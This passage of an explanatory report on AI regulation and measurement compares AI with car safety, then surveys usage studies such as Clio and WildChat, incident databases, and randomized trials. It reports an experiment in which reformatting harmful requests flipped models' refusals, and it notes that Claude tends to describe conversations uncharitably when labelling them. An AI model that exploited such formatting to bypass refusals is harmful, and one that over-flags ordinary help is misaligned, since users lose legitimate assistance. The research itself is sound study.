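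In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a different account in a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed six years earlier, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the victims, had studied Toyota's source code for many months. He told the court that one corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop the task that managed the throttle and leave it open, and that the backup checks might not catch this. He said NASA had wrongly believed that the memory corrected such errors. Toyota denied that its software was to blame. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Barr had shown how the car could accelerate out of control, but nobody could show that this had happened in the crash, because such a fault would leave no record.

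The Toyota case is therefore a problem for both camps. Regulators had thousands of reports about the cars' behaviour but still needed to inspect their internal workings. When they did, expert teams reached different conclusions about the Camry's throttle software, even though people had written it in a language designed to be read. Language models are harder to inspect because nobody wrote their parameters, so it would be optimistic to expect interpretability to certify a chatbot soon.

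### The objection from causal theory

Stanovsky and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, think the comparison fails at the crash test. Legislators expect benchmarks to do for AI what crash tests do for cars. When a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of what determines the result. The main quantity is the energy that the car's structure has to absorb:

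E = ½mv²

Here m is the car's mass and v is its speed. A crash at 50 km/h has a quarter of the energy of one at 100 km/h, so a single test gives information about a range of crashes.

Deep learning has no comparable theory. Suppose an assessor sees a language model refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Nobody knows exactly which features of the request caused the refusal, so nobody can say which other requests the model would refuse. Stanovsky and colleagues add that models often do well on a benchmark by exploiting "shortcuts", meaning accidental patterns in the questions, without being able to do the task.

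They also ran an experiment with 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark called AIR-Bench. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing such things as capital letters, punctuation and the introductory phrase while keeping the harmful content. They gave every version to 11 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and another model judged the 35,200 answers. Some models refused a request in one format and complied in another. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20 per cent.

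These models were fairly small even then, so the figures are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The experiment does show that a score from a single format is unreliable. Assessors can still measure how much scores vary between formats, as Stanovsky and colleagues did.

Statistics can also partly substitute for a theory. Suppose the housing charity draws 300 tenants' messages at random from a month's use, and a lawyer finds 15 wrong answers. The estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and the charity can calculate this without knowing anything about the model. But if Parliament changes the law on deposits and tenants start asking questions unlike any in the sample, the estimate may not apply to them. The charity has no theory that would let it reason about untested cases, as crash engineers do.

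Stanovsky and colleagues consider benchmarks built from real user interactions, but object that developers repeatedly adjust their models until they pass, so passing comes to depend on accidental features of the test. This is a serious problem for a published test that never changes, but much less serious for one that uses a fresh random sample of interactions every month.

Car engineers' theory also has gaps. In the 1990s, American airbags passed tests at about 48 km/h with a dummy the size of an average man, but killed children and small adults in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. Investigators discovered the problem by studying individual crashes, and in 2000 NHTSA issued rules requiring tests with smaller dummies.

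Carmakers have tuned their products to tests as well. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing cars by crashing the driver's side front corner into a barrier. Four years later, it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good scores on the driver's side, and only one earned a good score again.

### Drivers and medicines

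The way we license drivers and use medicines provides counterexamples to the causal-theory objection. An examiner passes a learner after a short drive, without studying how the learner's brain works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with little idea of how the drugs worked.

Stanovsky and colleagues answer that they don't idealise other regulation. They argue that when a car or a drug does unexpected harm, scientists revise their causal theory and regulators revise the rules, whereas deep learning offers no theory to revise. They conclude that nobody can be certain about deep learning "to any extent". The lawyer's 300 messages show that this is too strong. Airbags fit their account well. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, fits it less well, although they use it as an example. Doctors noticed the pattern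 of births, companies withdrew the drug in 1961, and the United States began to require proof from proper trials that a medicine worked. Scientists didn't identify the protein through which thalidomide does most of its damage until 2010, almost fifty years after regulators had improved the rules.

The comparison with medicines has a different weakness. A pharmacy sells the same molecule that was tested in the trial, and human bodies change slowly, so the trial's results stay relevant. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and last year's evidence is then about a model the chatbot no longer uses.

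Driving examiners know a great deal about people before the test starts. A learner who stops at one red light will almost certainly stop at another, even if it hangs at a different height. That assumption isn't safe for a model whose answers change with the capitalization of the prompt. Stanovsky and colleagues also point out that punishment can't reform an AI system as it can a person. Fines can still change how its developer behaves, and carmakers have paid many of them.

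Their proposal is closer to the car comparison than their title suggests. They want regulators to ignore a model's internals and regulate each use. For uses with grave consequences, they would require a human to supervise every suggestion, along with audits of real outputs. They would require warning labels like those on cigarettes for all other uses. They place autonomous vehicles in the supervised group, although Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a human driver.

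### Who understands the engine?

The traffic officer can ignore combustion partly because an engineer somewhere understands it. A reader of Schliesser's essay on opacity asked whether the same worry applied to cars and refrigerators, which he didn't understand either. Another reader replied that what matters is whether experts can reconstruct the cause when the system fails, not whether he understood it. In *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, Ruby (2026) similarly argues that engineers assemble a car from parts that each have a purpose, and could explain them all given enough time. Ruby thinks AI belongs with crops and livestock, which people have shaped without designing every part. Tripathi, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation in India, considers a good understanding of how a technology functions the first requirement for regulating it.

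Amodei has called AI developers' ignorance of their own creations "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Steam engines are a partial precedent. Engineers built them for about a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat behind them, and boilers kept exploding. In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate why, and in 1852 Congress set pressure limits for steamboats and created a system of inspectors. The government funded research but also regulated before its knowledge was complete. However, the engineers knew what each valve in their engines was for, while nobody knows what most parameters in a language model are for.

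Some cars now have the same problem, because learned models drive them. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints that certain Teslas braked hard for no obvious reason. According to the former adviser's article in IEEE Spectrum, experts at first blamed drivers who followed too closely, and the cause was still unknown when the article appeared. The complaints established that something was wrong, but engineers couldn't tell from them what to repair. Investigators have been able to explain other failures. After a driverless car operated by Cruise hit an articulated bus in 2023, the company traced the crash to a model that had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

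Sometimes a regulator only needs to know how a car behaves. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites Tesla's "rolling stop", a feature that let cars creep through stop signs. This was a clear breach of a clear rule. NHTSA warned that the feature could increase the risk of a crash, and Tesla disabled it.

Car specialists are asking for more interpretability where the cause of a failure is obscure. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* warned early on that regulators might struggle to probe neural networks in cars. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey, finds that traditional car safety standards suit predictable machines but fit learned ones poorly. According to the survey, future certification will probably combine explanations of a model's decisions with simulation and continuous reports from the road.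 In September 2026, MIT News described a method that translates a driving model's reasoning into concepts people can understand, so they can anticipate its mistakes.

An article from the National Academy of Engineering draws the opposite lesson from cars. Cars have fuel gauges because drivers are safer when they know something about the machine's internal state, and the article proposes similar displays for chatbots.

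The AI researcher David Krueger uses cars to make a different argument. *Cars and Elephants* (Krueger, 2022) compares a neural network to an elephant and a system built from understandable parts to a car that doesn't run yet. Krueger suggests that it may be easier to repair the car than to make the elephant safe. He argues that if researchers can break a network down into simple parts, they should also be more hopeful about building a system from such parts. In the comments, John Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to build the car, and that people study the elephant to learn the missing principles. Ryan Greenblatt objected that a researcher may be able to tell whether a model is lying without understanding all of it. Krueger doubted that much could be learned that way, but claimed only that people should seriously consider building from parts. His argument is about which technical research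 to pursue and doesn't address whether the public can judge AI by its conduct.

### What would count as a mile?

A car has one main job, and most of its risks come from doing that job. The same language model can write a poem, advise a tenant and run commands on a company's computers, so evidence from one use may be of little value in another. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety belongs to the whole system of people, organisations and machines, so no score for a component can establish it.

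The variety of uses also makes it hard to calculate a rate of harm. For cars the sum is simple:

death rate = deaths ÷ miles driven

In 2023, about 40,900 people died on American roads and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles, a rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The miles are the exposure, the amount of use against which officials measure harm. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that a fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers must also account for differences in location, weather, traffic and the drivers themselves. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites a 2016 paper on how many miles such a comparison would require.

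Language models have no agreed unit of use equivalent to miles driven. If the tenants' chatbot gives the wrong deadline 12 times in a month, its error rate depends on what the charity divides that number by.

| Unit of exposure | Amount in the month | Rate of wrong deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| Tenants who used the chatbot | 600 | 2 per cent |
| Conversations in which someone asked about a deadline | 150 | 8 per cent |

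All three rates are correct. A company that wanted to look safe would publish the first, but a tenant with a deadline should care about the third. Choosing a rate is even harder for a general chatbot, because a conversation may be a request for a synonym or an all-night discussion of suicide.

The count of harms is just as uncertain. A car crash leaves visible damage and usually brings the police, but a tenant who misses a deadline because an AI system gave her wrong advice may blame herself and never learn of the error. Volunteer-run databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so their totals depend on what journalists notice. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but AI still has no agreed register like the one NHTSA keeps for fatal crashes.

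### What the comparison supports

Car regulation gives good reasons to set limits on outcomes and have people outside the company check them in real use, which officials can do before anyone has explained how the machine works. But it doesn't justify giving up the power to inspect the machine's inner workings. Investigators in the Volkswagen and Toyota cases got as far as they did because authorities could refuse approval, demand documents or compel a company to show its code to an expert. An AI regulator who could only count complaints would have less power than car regulators.

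The comparison also fits a particular product better than it fits the underlying model. The housing charity can choose a question about a deadline as its unit, have a lawyer check a new random sample each month, record complaints, and switch the chatbot off if the error rate passes a limit. The model's developer can't do the same for every customer, because it doesn't know all the ways the model is used.

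The facts don't support Mensch's remark about engines. American regulators certify the engines of heavy lorries separately, on a test bench, before anyone installs them in a vehicle. They can do this because engineers know which speeds and loads to expect on the road, whatever the lorry carries. To test a language model in the same way, a regulator would need a comparable list of the conditions that matter, and nobody yet knows how to write one.

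## How is everyday use of language models observed?

A regulator who wanted to list the situations in which people use a chatbot would start with records of what they already ask it. AI companies hold almost all of those records. Outside researchers collect conversations from volunteers, question users, watch people at work or gather reports of harm. All these sources describe use, but finding out whether AI changed someone's wages or health takes an experiment or a comparison with people who didn't use it.

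### How Clio summarises conversations

The housing charity could ask a volunteer to read all 4,000 conversations that people have with its chatbot in a month. Anthropic can't do that with Claude, which receives millions of messages a day, many of them private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's solution, in which a language model reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

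Clio first extracts attributes, or "facets", from each conversation in a sample. Ordinary code can extract simple facets, such as the number of messages. For facets that depend on meaning, a model answers a question about the conversation, such as what task the user wants done, under instructions to leave out private details. If the tenant with the withheld deposit had gone to Claude, the model might have described her task as "write to a landlord about a deposit".

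Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into a set number of clusters. It starts with a provisional centre for each cluster, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Letters about deposits should end up near letters about broken boilers and far from recipes. A model then reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down through thousands of narrower uses.

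Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Another model then reads the remaining descriptions and deletes any that could identify a person or a small group. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final output from 5,000 conversations, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

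To test accuracy, the team had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is good at finding patterns nobody thought to look for. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam network, which Anthropic banned. Rare behaviour is harder to find because one user planning something terrible won't form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

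### What the two largest companies report

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, uses the same approach. The newest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), samples conversations continuously, whereas earlier editions each covered seven days. A model labels each conversation by its purpose, the kind of output Claude produced and how much the user left for Claude to decide. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of these conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends.

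Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. This is a useful check on the labels, because the deadline doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Anthropic also found that the typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of exchange, while the typical session in Claude Code, its programming tool, took a single prompt. Studying only one of these products would give a wrong idea of how closely people supervise Claude's writing.

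OpenAI's main study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It analyzes one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample excludes business accounts, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations and logged-out users. After software removed personal details, the model GPT-5-mini assigned each message to one of 24 categories. It also received up to ten earlier messages as context, because a request like "10 more" is unclear on its own.

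By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29 per cent of messages, while writing and seeking information made up about 24 per cent each. The share unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. An earlier ranking put therapy and companionship first, but it was based on examples from Reddit and other websites, where people are probably more likely to post about confiding in a chatbot than about having it edit an email.

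OpenAI now updates these figures in a series called Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 spreadsheets in the October 2026 release, which covers a million messages a month.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
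| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

This series isn't comparable with the figures in the 2025 paper because OpenAI has recalculated the earlier months, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The 2025 paper put work at 27 per cent of messages in June 2025, so comparing that with the latest 32.2 per cent would wrongly suggest that work use was growing again.

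OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so the fall since 2024 also does not mean that people do less work with AI. A programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex disappears from the figures, as does an office worker whose employer buys a company plan. Chatterji and colleagues suspected something similar when they saw requests for technical help decline.

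Comparing usage between companies is even harder. Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of all ChatGPT messages in the 2025 paper and 33 per cent of work-related Claude conversations in an early study. The products attract different users, and the percentages are also shares of different totals.

### How labelling errors distort a rare use

All these shares depend on a model's labels, and even a small error rate can badly distort an estimate of something rare. Suppose 20 of the charity's 4,000 conversations, or 0.5 per cent, involve a landlord who has threatened to change the locks. The charity uses a model to label every conversation, and the model catches 90 per cent of the real threats but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other conversations.

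| | Conversations | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord has threatened a lockout | 20 | 18 |
| No such threat | 3,980 | 80 |
| Total | 4,000 | 98 |

The charity would report that 2.45 per cent of conversations involve a threatened lockout, about five times the true share. If the real threats doubled to 40, the model would flag about 115 conversations, an apparent rise of only 17 per cent. Estimates for common uses are much more accurate. If half the conversations were about deposits, a model with the same error rates would flag 46 per cent of all conversations.

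A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The formula works only if the false alarm rate is very accurate. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human judgement, but Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the paper, notes that they used only 149 conversations and that the human judges often disagreed. Suppose the charity checked its model on 149 conversations without threats and found three false alarms. That is 2 per cent, but with so few cases the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.8 per cent. With those values, the formula gives a true share of lockout threats between zero and 2.3 per cent. OpenAI's 1.9 per cent for relationships and personal reflection is therefore much less reliable than its 24 per cent for writing,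 though both come from the same huge sample.

A model can also undercount. *WildFeedback* (2024) compared a GPT model's labels of user satisfaction with human ones. The model found only 48 per cent of the cases that people had labelled dissatisfied, and 83 per cent of the cases it flagged were correct. It would therefore have flagged about 58 cases for every 100 that people labelled dissatisfied (0.48 ÷ 0.83). For satisfied users, both figures were about 73 per cent, so the total was about right even though roughly a quarter of the model's "satisfied" labels were wrong.

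The charity can correct its estimate by having someone read the 98 flagged conversations, but a study that protects privacy by letting nobody read the conversations can't do this.

The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic, which has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", let three outside research groups design studies of Claude's users and described the results in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In the report's appendix, Anthropic warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Claude also tends to describe conversations uncharitably, so ordinary help with a legal problem may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic discarded the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad phrasing had made them misleading. The accuracy figures in the original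 Clio paper apply only to topics. Nobody had tested Clio's judgements of how Claude behaved or how users felt, and Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to estimate how common a harm is.

### Conversations collected with consent

The best-known collection from outside the companies is WildChat. Its creators put two chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, and let people use them free in return for their conversations. Users had to agree to two notices before they could start. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the second, which included the words "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The creators then removed names and other identifying details. *WildChat* (2024) reports 1,054,528 conversations in the first release.

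Anyone can read WildChat's conversations and relabel them, so researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have used the dataset to test their classifiers. But free, anonymous access makes the sample unrepresentative. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that users may have brought WildChat sensitive or forbidden tasks that they would have kept away from an ordinary account. Heavy users are over-represented, and Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generator prompts. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but because of this skew, some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

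A later release, WildChat-4.8M, is bigger but messier. It has no user accounts, so researchers have to use scrambled internet addresses to guess which conversations came from the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks. It also excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the huge spikes in traffic, which didn't look like people chatting.

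Smaller collections can record more about the setting. *EduWild* (2026) covers 217 chatbots that 85 educators built during an online course, along with each bot's instructions and attached files. Of its 1,726 conversations, only 900 came from the people the bots were meant for. The rest came from the authors and their colleagues testing the bots. A researcher who didn't know this would have counted those tests as real use.

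### Asking people and watching them work

Surveys can include people who don't appear in usage logs. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists about their research in early 2026 and found that 81 per cent had tried chatbots, but only 20 per cent had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. Usage logs can't provide either percentage because they leave out people who don't use the tools.

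The June Economic Index combined the two methods by linking about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their sessions. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects than those who worked through tasks with it. This could be because delegating brings benefits, but Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. Two-thirds of respondents said they were learning more with AI, but people can't reliably judge whether their own skills are fading.

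The survey also showed a limit of the Index, which labels tasks but doesn't identify who is doing them. Managers were 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, apparently because managers use Claude for other things. Frequency of use also doesn't show how important a task is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, a third of researchers' Claude sessions involved data analysis, but scientists who answered a survey gave more weight to generating ideas and gathering data.

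Interviews let people explain themselves. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries. An Israeli lawyer said that AI saved time on contracts, but also feared losing the ability to read without it. Labeling that lawyer's sessions by topic would record contract review but not this fear. However, the sample includes only Claude users willing to talk to an AI about AI, and a model helped pick out the themes and quotations.

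Workplace studies can detect changes that don't show up in any single conversation. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees had started building tools to keep track of the agents instead. But Anthropic is an AI company studying itself, and it may be years ahead of other employers or just different from them.

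Ethnographers spend months watching people work, as Sarah Lebovitz and two colleagues did with radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. The AI tools there were image classifiers, not language models, but the finding illustrates what the method can reveal. The tools often disagreed with the doctors without giving a reason, and in only one department did doctors consistently take the results into account. Software logs would have recorded the tools running in all three. However, ethnography is slow, and one hospital isn't enough to tell how common the pattern is.

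### Incident databases

Researchers often use public databases to study harms. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. Someone submits a link, usually to a news story, and an editor decides whether it describes an actual or near harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. If so, the editor creates a new incident or adds the story to an existing one, and records who built the system, who used it and who was hurt. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automates much of this work, using software to find and group news articles.

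The number of news reports about AI incidents can differ greatly from the number of incidents. In 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and newspapers around the world covered it. In a careful database, all those stories count as one incident.

Neither count is a rate. The number of incidents in a database depends on four things:

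recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms someone notices and reports × share of reports that editors accept

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year and one in 10,000 does harm. If 2 per cent of these 1,000 harms reach the incident database, it records 20. The next year, use triples and the developer halves the rate of harm, so there are 1,500 harms. Because journalists have become interested, 4 per cent now reach the database, which records 60. The count has tripled, although each conversation is half as likely to do harm.

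Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a list of court decisions about material that AI invented. Because judges write these decisions down, his list probably misses fewer of the cases that courts notice than a list based on news would. But nobody knows how many court filings lawyers draft with AI, so the list can't be used to estimate how often these filings contain fake cases. Incident databases are better suited to showing that a kind of failure happens and to supplying cases detailed enough to investigate.

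### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't record what happens after the user closes the window. A Stanford group, one of the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot, found that over half the conversations it studied involved work that affected other people or would be hard to undo. For that kind of work, what happens afterwards matters most. Claude may have written the tenant an excellent letter, but the log won't show whether she sent it or got her deposit back. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining Clio with surveys and studies of real-world effects.

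The users in the logs aren't representative of the public. In the linked Economic Index survey, 12 per cent of respondents were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. ChatGPT's users are a much broader group, but a study of them still leaves out everyone who avoids chatbots, including people whose employers or landlords use AI on them.

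Companies also decide what to release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to keep usage data to themselves. The pilot was a real step towards independence, since the outside groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, ran every analysis itself, and removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters, including descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. OpenAI lets anyone download its spreadsheets but keeps the messages, so outsiders who distrust its labels can't apply their own. Those labels show what a conversation was about, such as recipes, shopping, translation or fiction, but not whether the advice was correct.

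## How do researchers measure what AI does to people and institutions?

Suppose the housing charity telephones tenants three months after they first asked for help and finds that 60 per cent of those who used the chatbot recovered their deposits, compared with 45 per cent of those who didn't. The chatbot may have helped, but the tenants who used it may also have been the ones who kept their paperwork or had a free evening to pursue a claim, and might have done just as well without it. Better logs wouldn't resolve this, because they can't record what would have happened to the same tenants without the chatbot.

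A causal effect is the difference between those two outcomes:

effect on one tenant = outcome with the chatbot − outcome without it

Nobody can observe how the same tenant would fare both with and without the chatbot, since each tenant either used it or didn't. Researchers instead estimate an average effect across many people, which requires a comparison group to show how the people who used the system would have fared without it.

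### Random assignment

The most reliable way to form the two groups is by chance. The charity could flip a coin for each new tenant, offering the chatbot for heads and its old leaflet for tails. Organised tenants are then equally likely to land in either group, as are tenants with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to record. The difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of offering the chatbot instead of the leaflet. Comparing the chatbot with a telephone adviser might give a very different answer.

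Chance can still leave the groups uneven, especially if they are small. If 58 per cent of 200 tenants recover their deposits with the chatbot and 50 per cent of another 200 do so with the leaflet, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of almost 10 points. The chatbot's true effect might be anywhere from lowering the recovery rate by 2 points to raising it by 18. With 2,000 tenants in each group, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

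### Experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised tasks instead of people. They work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from public software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because every programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between programmers couldn't explain the result.

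Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 per cent. After finishing, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, so a survey would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

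The trial was small enough that chance could affect the result. The tasks on which programmers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts they made before the coin flip. Without an adjustment for this, the estimated slowdown would have been 34 per cent.

Earlier experiments had found large gains on set exercises, such as a 56 per cent speed-up in building a simple web server. These programmers worked on projects they knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code and had standards nobody had fully written down. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, but it left out required tests and documentation. A test that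 scored only whether the code worked would have made the tools look useful. How much time the tools saved or wasted depended on what the programmer already knew, which can't be found in a model's parameters.

In August 2025 the organisation began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

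METR doesn't trust either estimate. More programmers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. The missing tasks were mostly ones where programmers expected AI to help most, so the true time savings were probably larger. Some programmers also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken.

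Surveying people directly avoids these problems, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

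Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models had beaten experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, but nobody knew whether a beginner could turn their advice into working experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of practical work. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from three companies, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks imitated the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

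Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, this does not show that models are useless to beginners. The interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent would succeed with models and 19 per cent without. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

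Of the people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against an enormous benefit from the models of mid-2025, but a moderate benefit remains quite possible.

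The benefit was much clearer on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but anyone who had used the computer-based results to predict the laboratory results would have overestimated the benefit.

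The trial also suggested why. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and beginners would have struggled to notice. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

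### Political persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, enough to measure quite small differences. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

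The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by an average of 11.8 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.6 points for the August 2024 version, which differed only in its later training. GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger, shifted them by 10.5 points. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points (interval 1.1 to 2.1). Developers can look up a model's size without recruiting participants, but size was a poor guide to persuasiveness among the leading models.

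Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned the models' debating strategies at random. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument to fit the listener's moral values, a technique that political psychologists have recommended, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

The factual strategy also made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to explain why the strategy persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

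Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. If only 2 per cent of voters had such a conversation, a 10-point effect on each would move average opinion by 0.2 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI beats expert human persuaders in written conversation, but that doesn't show how many people would choose to have such a conversation.

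Researchers can later do some of this work without human participants. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. Two open models became 2.3 points more persuasive when this predictor chose among their candidate replies. Developers could use such a predictor in a laboratory behaviour test, but training it first required data from tens of thousands of people, and it could become less accurate as people get used to arguing with machines.

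### Chatbots and loneliness

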